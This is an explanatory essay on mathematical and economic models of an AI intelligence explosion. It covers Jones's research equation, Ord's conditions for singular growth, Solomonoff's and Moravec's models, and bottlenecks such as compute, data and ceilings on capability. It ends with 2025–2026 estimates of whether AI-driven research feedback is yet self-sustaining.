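Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects A to become infinite. In physics, an infinity in a model often means that something the model leaves out must become important before that point. The equation can still describe much of A's growth better than an exponential does. In the table's three cases, a thousandfold gain takes about 15 years with p = 0.8, seven years with p = 1 and less than four with p = 1.2. Those differences would matter even if the p = 1.2 curve flattened soon afterwards.

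### Jones's equation with AI researchers

The value of p depends on how research works. Many models of AI progress borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for people working at the same time repeating one another's work and having to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, doubling A lowers the percentage growth rate that the same researchers produce by about 24%.

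With a fixed number of human researchers and any β above zero, growth is slower than exponential. Jones explained the steady exponential growth of technology by the growth of the population, which kept supplying more researchers. AI could supply them much faster. Suppose AI systems do all the research, C is the computing power available to them, and A is the efficiency of their software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so:

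L = C·A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δ·C^λ is a constant. The equation then has the same form as the one at the start, with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, meaning the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Forecasters often express the same condition using the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, so is p. With λ = 1, r is about 1.7 in the earlier example where each doubling in efficiency took 50% more research than the one before, and about 0.76 in the example where it took two and a half times as much.

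The two numbers are easy to confuse, partly because Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p. They share a threshold, but r determines only whether progress would accelerate with fixed computing power, not how sharply. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2, which leads to infinity in year 5 on the table's assumptions. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5, but p is 1.1 and infinity comes in year 10.

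The weakest part of this derivation is the equation L = C·A. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a workforce that grows as AI systems get both better and faster at research, but the equation includes only the growth in quantity. Ord therefore says it describes a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the best plan would presumably increase both their number and their intelligence.

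*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that treating quantity as a substitute for quality implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The objection is compatible with Ord's point. Once AI systems can do every research task as well as the best people, the simple equation may understate their progress. Before then, the equation can overstate their progress, because adding more systems does not help with a necessary task that none of them can do.

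### Several loops at once

AI researchers could also improve chips, and better AI could earn money that pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these effects as two feedback loops: a technological loop, in which progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output finances further research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

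Two feedback loops can together accelerate growth even if each would slow down by itself. Suppose AI systems do all the research on both software and chips, and each doubling of their labour leads to 0.7 doublings in software efficiency and 0.5 doublings in chip performance. The amount of AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so each doubling of labour leads to 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 further doublings, and growth accelerates.

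Even a small amount of automation can matter in a field where returns are high. For chips, the earlier figure of about 15% more research per doubling of performance makes r about 5. Suppose AI did 5% of chip research and its labour counted in that proportion. A doubling of AI labour would then add 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 doublings in chip performance, enough to push a software loop with r = 0.8 over the threshold. This calculation ignores the time manufacturers need to turn better designs into working chips.

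In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough. The six-year figure is not a forecast, since the scenario applies only once software research is fully automated. The more useful finding is that a software feedback loop too weak to accelerate on its own could still contribute to an explosion.

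*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for adding up the loops. The rule uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% rise in another. If 1% more efficient software makes AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%, the strength of that loop is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The sum of the strengths of all the loops plays the same role as p. If the sum is above 1, AI progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration. In Jones's equation with AI researchers, the direct effect of existing technology on new discoveries contributes 1 − β and the loop through AI labour contributes λ, so the total is again 1 + λ − β.

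Feedback loops can also run between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. It finds that improvements shared across organisations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A regulator who checked each company separately could therefore miss a runaway loop that spans several of them.

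### Solomonoff, Moravec and the effect of a floor

The speed explosion described earlier, in which the doubling time starts at two years and halves each time, so that speed becomes infinite after four years, is the case p = 2. Jones's equation gives this case only when λ is 1 and β is 0, meaning that no research effort is duplicated and ideas never get harder to find. These assumptions are very favourable, but the result does not depend on them entirely. If each doubling needed 15% more research than the one before, as with chips, speed would become infinite after about 4.7 years instead of four.

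Computer speed no longer reaches infinity if there is a limit to how short the doubling time can be. The next table shows how many times faster computers would become under different limits, starting from the same two-year doubling time.

| Shortest possible doubling time | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (no acceleration) | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 1 year | 8 | 32 | 512 |
| 6 months | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
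| 3 months | 32 | 8,192 | about 540 million |
| No limit | infinite | | |

If the doubling time cannot fall below three months, growth becomes an ordinary exponential after three and a half years, with speed multiplying by 16 every year. This limit rules out a mathematical singularity but still allows an enormous increase in capability.

Ord credits the halving series to Solomonoff, but the model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) was more complicated. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing was halving every four years and that people would spend steadily on machines to work alongside human computer scientists. Once the machines contributed as much as the humans, the research community would be twice as large and costs would halve every two years.

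Solomonoff's equations always reach infinity, and spending determines when. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the human community of computer scientists, the equations reach infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of that spending they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth they take more than 21. Cutting spending by a factor of 100 therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because the falling price of computing makes up for much of the difference. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he recognized that his model depended on undiscovered technologies. His actual prediction was that the research community would probably become at least 100 times larger over the 11 years of the second case.

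Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, also modelled a gradual handover from people to computers. He assumed that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing speed by the same factor. People working at a steady pace then produce a regular Moore's law. If computers also add knowledge, in proportion to their speed, computing speed becomes infinite in a finite time. If human work alone would double speed every two years, computers add 1% as much knowledge as people about 13 years before the singularity and as much as people only two years before it. Progress would look like the regular Moore's law for most of that period.

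Moravec thought his link between knowledge and speed was surely too optimistic. New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge may take more computing. He tried much weaker links and found that most of them still produced a singularity. When speed rose only in direct proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential and there was no singularity, but there was one when speed rose with the square of knowledge.

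### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In dA/dt = k·A^p, super-exponential growth is always singular, since both begin as soon as p exceeds 1. Other equations separate them. Moravec found one in 2003, in which the growth rate rises in step with the logarithm of A:

dA/dt = A·(1 + log A)

Starting from A = 1, this curve reaches about 6 in year 1, 600 in year 2, 190 million in year 3 and 2 × 10²³ in year 4, when the curve for p = 1.2 is at 3,125. The p = 1.2 curve becomes infinite in year 5, but this one never does, because its doubling times shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of such a series grows without limit. If the logarithmic factor is squared, the doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, so the curve reaches a singularity.

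Ord gives the general test. If dA/dt is some function f(A) that stays positive, the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all the small times needed for each small gain:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. Growth with a logarithmic factor could occur if, for example, each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers rose. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this kind of curve to a singular one because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thought the possibility would matter little if progress were continuous, since even a small amount of duplication or a small rise in difficulty could remove it.

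Progress comes in steps, because each AI system has to exist before it can help make the next. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If every generation takes a year, there are only five generations in five years, and each adds a finite amount, so no singularity can occur, however large the gains become.

Generation time is therefore not interchangeable with doubling time. Suppose each generation takes a year, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to six, then three, then one and a half. It approaches zero, as in Solomonoff's series, but A remains finite at every date. A is 32,768 after four years and about two billion after five.

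Ord proves what he calls the Singularity Theorem for growth in steps. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains. Growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- the generation times have a finite sum, so infinitely many generations fit into a finite period;
- the gains add up without limit, so A eventually passes every finite level.

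The first is the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher's paradox about completing infinitely many steps. Ord calls the second the *boundlessness condition*. Without the Zeno condition, only finitely many generations can finish by any given date, so their finite gains add up to a finite total. Without boundlessness, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations. If both hold, the generation times add up to a finite total, and A passes every finite level before that much time has elapsed.

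Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one of Ord's examples, generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth generation, about two years in, it has 620 digits. Growth is still not singular, because the generation times shrink too slowly. In his other example, growth is singular even though A rises by only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because the generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. After about two years A has risen from 1 to roughly 3, and a gain of ten would take thousands of generations.

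These examples are extreme, but they show that singular growth is a poor measure of danger, since people would have far more to fear from the process that never reaches infinity. The theorem is more useful for showing that a curve like Solomonoff's requires a generation time that can shrink towards zero. Ord thinks this highly unlikely. Developing a successor to the most advanced machines for printing chips takes decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, in seconds, but the gains would probably run out soon if the model stayed the same.

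Real companies improve tools and models all the time, so the loops overlap instead of forming separate generations. Ord also considers a continuous version, in which today's progress depends on the capability of AI some time ago, and finds that a fixed delay again rules out a singularity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly finds that when research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly feedback can amplify progress.

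### Why measurements cannot settle the question

Suppose the monthly growth rate of some measure of AI capability, A, rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and went on rising by ten percentage points a month. A would then grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is more than a thousandfold in the first year but finite at every date. Someone using dA/dt = k·A^p would wrongly conclude from the first three rates that p was above 1 and that a singularity was coming.

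Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the whole course of the process, but observers can see only the part that has already happened, so slow growth could still lead to an explosion and fast growth could still fizzle out. Ord nonetheless counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also consider how the exponent is changing and how far the generation time can fall, and he suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

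Small errors in p also matter. After four years in the first table's model, A is about 55 with p = 1 and about 59 with p = 1.01. Only the second curve is singular, but no existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to distinguish the two reliably.

The apparent rate of growth also depends on the choice of measure. Chalmers's warning that growth may look linear on one scale and exponential on another applies to super-exponential growth as well. It has less force against singular growth, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. But a measure can go to infinity without anything infinite happening. For example, if a machine stops making mistakes, its average running time between mistakes becomes infinite, while its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100.

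Ord applies this to the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs for the task. A system with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of the tested kind reliably at any length. It might still be poor at learning from few examples or at original work, so it would not necessarily be as intelligent as a person.

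### The phases of an explosion

If generation time has a floor, the explosion changes shape when it gets there. Ord finds it quite plausible that each generation would continue to improve AI by a fixed proportion, in which case there would be four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth.
2. AI does more and more of the research, the generation time falls, and growth is super-exponential.
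3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. AI approaches some ceiling on capability, and progress levels off.

For example, suppose each generation is 50% more capable than the last, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If this continued forever, A would reach infinity after ten years. If no generation can take less than a month, the acceleration stops after a little over nine years and 24 generations. Capability grows by 50% in the first year. Once the acceleration stops, it grows about 130-fold a year until it nears the ceiling. During the second phase, an observer could fit a singular curve closely to the data.

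Whether this counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which never happens in Ord's phases. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses it for very rapid and accelerating progress that results in significantly superhuman AI, which Ord's phases could easily produce. The looser definition is the relevant one for the argument about extinction, because none of that argument's later premises requires an infinite quantity.

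Even acceleration that stops early could be dangerous. Ord imagines AI making research ten times faster but no faster than that, so each year brings a decade's progress. If efficiency would have doubled each year with human researchers, it would now grow about a thousandfold a year, while safety research, company decisions and public debate might continue at about the same speed as before. A company six months behind the leader would be behind by five years of progress at the old pace. Solomonoff expected a hundredfold increase, and imagined people having to absorb relativity, cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons, space travel and computers in a single year.

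## What could slow or stop the process

The version of Jones's equation that includes AI researchers treats labour as the only input to new discoveries. AI research also requires chips for experiments, data for training, and time to build each new system. If one of these runs short, the feedback loop weakens even when AI systems supply all the labour. Thorstad made this point about bottlenecks in general, and since 2025 economists and AI researchers have tried to find out which bottlenecks are real.

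### Computing power for experiments

Developers test most ideas by training models with and without them, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the rest. If AI systems did the research, the number of researchers could grow a thousandfold while the supply of chips barely changed.

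How much the extra researchers would achieve depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, for example because researchers discard bad ideas before testing them, and complements if more of one is little use without more of the other.

The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies that minimize their costs will increase computing power per employee by σ%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how research effort grows if computing power stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally important.

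| Increase in research labour | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| 1 million times | about 250,000 times | just under 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added this choice to Jones's equation. If labour and computing power are substitutes, the condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips is still that λ is greater than β. If they are complements, β has to be below zero, which means that ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. When σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's weight in research. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, progress would accelerate if the inputs were substitutes. If σ were 1 and labour had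 half the weight, λ would in effect be 0.3, and progress would slow down.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the simpler version of the model, σ is 2.58, so labour and computing power are strong substitutes.

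The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the most advanced models. As those models grew, each experiment took more computing power, so the price of an experiment rose faster than wages even though computing got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

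Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fits badly with the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Using a fixed ratio also means that the second version assumes a constant number of large experiments, which Whitfill and Wu admit could make its result badly wrong. The first result is less stable than they suggest, because σ fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

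People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this would help only if AI systems kept getting better at using tests on small models to predict how large ones will behave. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle the matter by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

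### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Small experiments are a poor guide if the best ideas show their value only in large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that this was true of the most important ideas of the past decade. They began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

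Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period, and compared how much computing power each model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the changes, made individually, improved efficiency less than twofold. Together they improved it 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. Even after the researchers added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

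Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they compared models of different sizes. Before 2017, language models typically used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network since replaced by Transformers. To match a Transformer at a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power, and at a better level it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the scale of training in 2023, the trend implies a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text gives another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Measured logarithmically, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct. For someone still training very small models, the gain may have been only about twentyfold, less than the researchers attribute to ten years of Moore's law.

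An intelligence explosion driven by software alone has to happen with a roughly fixed amount of computing power. Forecasters estimate the returns to research from years when the computing power used to train notable models grew about fourfold annually. If that growth caused some of the measured progress in algorithms, the returns on fixed hardware would be lower than estimated.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. A mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any size. If a developer trained ever larger models of this kind without any new ideas, their algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

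The figure of 352 is uncertain, because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and a small error in the trend becomes a large one at the scale of 2023. The study also leaves out later methods, including those behind reasoning models. But Cunningham and colleagues accept its main point, and illustrate it with an extreme case in which T is the computing power used for training:

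capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100. Capability then stays at 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

They also argue that the past may be misleading because developers expected to have more chips every year, and so had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large models. With a fixed supply, developers or their AI systems would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as many academic laboratories already do. Historical data cannot show how well that search would go. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly distinguishes the main question, whether a takeoff could happen with total computing power held constant, from concrete questions that are easier to study.

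### Ideas that get harder to find

Even with plenty of chips, researchers may run out of easy discoveries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) models long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. Across a range of industries, products and firms, it found that research effort had risen substantially while productivity had fallen sharply.

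Their best-known case is the eighteenfold fall in chip research productivity that Thorstad cites. If 1,000 people could once double a chip's transistor density in two years, the same number would now need about 36 years, assuming that progress is proportional to staff. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an earlier draft, says that productivity falls by about 6.8% a year, so it halves roughly every ten years.

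An intelligence explosion could still happen even if new ideas become harder to find, because better AI would supply the extra research labour. Cunningham and colleagues note that in earlier technologies, from farming to semiconductors, existing knowledge did not make new discoveries easy enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Studies of past AI research suggest the same. The case for an explosion therefore depends on an additional feedback loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI.

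In Jones's equation, progress can slow as new ideas become harder to find, but it never stops. Ord points out that this is a by-product of the equation's simple form, and that a real field could run out of improvements. The history of chips cannot show whether AI will run out of them, because transistor counts were still doubling when Bloom and his co-authors studied them.

### Better data

Economists usually count any AI progress that extra computing power cannot explain as progress in algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of this progress comes from better training data. For example, he considers the architecture of the Chinese model Qwen3 practically identical to that of Meta's older Llama 2, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much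 closer to the tasks that developers test.

Millidge acknowledged that he had no detailed evidence, and proposed training old and new designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale they tried, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient.

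Patel and Han's experiment was small, and they warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room for lower-quality material. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, an effect their test could not measure. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from data at no more than threefold and call that figure highly uncertain. The two results are hard to compare because one study measured how well models predict text and the other measured how well they answer questions.

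If data is the main source of progress, more AI researchers will help only as far as they can find or produce better data. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same scrape of the web, and selecting from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains. AI companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they build imitation websites where models can practise. Millidge thinks that covering every human skill this way would be very slow and expensive, and would be unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

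But AI systems might be able to do much of this work. Patel and Han report a comment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data look like ones that automated researchers could find by training on different selections of data and seeing which works best. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems could help design new practice tasks. This is easiest when a computer can check the answers, for example by running tests on a program.

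### Rapid progress in only some abilities

Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which raise output across the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the research loop to continue. AI could improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and games, where results are quick to check, but much more slowly at work such as managing a company, where the results of a decision may take years to appear.

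AI research could accelerate while most users saw progress slow down. Suppose the efficiency of algorithms grows by 10% in one year, 20% in the next and 40% in the third, but each 1% gain in efficiency raises broad capabilities by 0.5% in the first year, 0.2% in the second and 0.05% in the third. Broad capabilities would then grow by 5%, 4% and 2%. Ord similarly doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current kinds of AI succeed in fields that have no clear rule for rating answers.

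Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they do not assume it would stay narrow. A system working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use, which would help with almost everything.

Uneven ability could also interrupt the research loop itself, and produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, and their computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows from:

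1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the first process accounts for 10% of the cost and the second for 90%, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times more efficient reduces the total cost from 100 to 19, so A rises more than fivefold. Another tenfold improvement reduces the total only to 10.9, because most of the remaining cost comes from the first process. As in Thorstad's example, A cannot rise more than tenfold.

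A spurt also ends if the process AI is improving can't get much better. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even the best programming can only double its speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing takes few resources, as in making finished models run more efficiently, and less with new architectures, which take a lot to test. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that one change of architecture, from LSTMs to Transformers, produced 72% of the gains they reconstructed. AI might therefore be slowest to help with new architectures, the kind of discovery that produced most of those gains.

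If rapid AI progress stalls because one process has been neglected, it can resume once AI learns to improve that process. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks by a fixed percentage with each 1% advance in technology, so this bottleneck gradually eases. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could remain even when no research task requires humans.

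### Training time, chips and money

Training a new model takes months, although more efficient methods could shorten that time. A minimum time per generation would rule out growth to infinity, but progress could still be very fast, as the earlier examples showed.

Making chips is slower, especially when it requires new production methods. But AI systems could design better chips for existing factories, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power of the world's AI chips already grows about 3.3-fold a year. An explosion that ran short of chips might therefore slow to the rate at which companies could get more, and higher revenue from better AI would help pay for them.

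Growth in computing power has limits too. If spending tripled every year, it would rise from 1% of world output to all of it in just over four years, although computing power can grow faster than spending while chips get cheaper. Electricity supply and public opposition may limit it sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

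### Ceilings on capability

Ord lists six ceilings that could end an intelligence explosion. The most basic is a limit on intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict some chaotic systems. Another is a limit on how much intelligence a given amount of resources can produce. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, so a mind that needed the energy of many stars would have to wait a long time for it.

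Two more limits come from the technology in use. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. The fifth limit is missing training data, especially about things that people know how to do but have never put into words. Finally, progress may stall before it reaches any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. Ord concludes that different intelligence explosions could end at different levels, some well below perfect rationality.

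These limits have different consequences for the argument that AI could cause human extinction. An intelligence explosion may never begin if AI researchers cannot make progress without more large experiments, if ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows, or if better algorithms need ever more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but no evidence so far shows that it must stay that way.

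Training times and chip production are more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one. If software alone cannot sustain an explosion, a slower one that includes chip design and manufacture is still possible. The delay would give people more time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour, which is relevant to the fifth premise of the extinction argument.

A ceiling on an intelligence explosion weakens the argument only if it is low enough for people to keep control. Nothing in Ord's list implies that any ceiling lies near the human level. The best chess programs, for example, still fall short of perfect play, but no human can beat them.

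## What measurements of AI research in 2025 and 2026 show

AI systems already help make better AI systems. Whether this help can keep progress speeding up without more people or chips depends on how much software improves with extra research, and on how much extra research a better AI system makes possible. Economists have estimated the first of these from past data. Most of the evidence about how much AI contributes to research comes from figures that AI companies publish about themselves.

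### Estimates of the returns to research

Once AI systems do all the research, software progress accelerates even with no additional chips if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. For example, if research effort doubled while the computing power needed for the same result fell to a quarter, r would be 2.

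Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on efficiency gains in image recognition, language models and other software. They concluded that r could well be above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden assumed that r would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI took over the research, with a central value of about 1.2.

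The pace of progress differs greatly across that range. If no research effort is duplicated and r stays at 0.4, each doubling in software efficiency takes nearly three times as long as the one before, and progress soon becomes very slow. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 40% less. Davidson and Houlden also allowed for r to fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the gains from more computing power.

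These percentages are only as reliable as the range for r used to calculate them. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the estimates fell on both sides of 1 and were very uncertain. They also thought the available measures of research effort and its results were very imperfect. The work on algorithms and scale suggests that past growth in computing power may also have inflated the estimates.

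### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Davidson and Houlden modelled a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues investigated whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration while people still do much of the work. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. One point is a small step, equal to the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8.

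The calculation multiplies three numbers, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1:

returns to research × growth in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software

Cunningham and colleagues calculated the returns to research by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. They used an estimate that efficiency triples every year. The number of staff at leading AI companies and the supply of AI chips had each been roughly tripling every year too, so the returns are about 1.

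The last number in the product, about 6.5, comes from how models' ECI scores rise with the computing power used to train them, assuming that better software has the same effect as more computing power. Doubling software efficiency would then add about 4.5 ECI points (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2).

Nobody has measured the middle number, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With returns of 1, doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, which adds 4.5 ECI points. Those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort again, so each point has to raise effort by about 15% (ln 2 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.15).

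They then compared this threshold with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. It was unclear then whether AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. If research effort did quadruple over those 16 points, it grew by about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, it would have had to grow almost twelvefold over the same 16 points.

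At 9% per point, each doubling in software efficiency leads to only about 0.56 further doublings, so the effect fades, though it could still be large. On the same figures, a permanent doubling in human researchers and chips would eventually produce about 2.3 doublings in software efficiency, compared with one without the feedback. The loop can therefore make AI progress much faster while still depending on a growing supply of people and chips.

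The 15% threshold also depends heavily on how fast software is improving, and published estimates vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from better initial training at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. A 2026 estimate of the total gain from every stage of training is tenfold a year. The table shows the threshold recalculated for each estimate, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

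| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Returns to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, a fourfold rise in research effort over 16 points would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore holds only if software is improving more slowly than that or research effort has not quadrupled.

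### Why a fourfold uplift is probably too high

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It is the engineers' own impression, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

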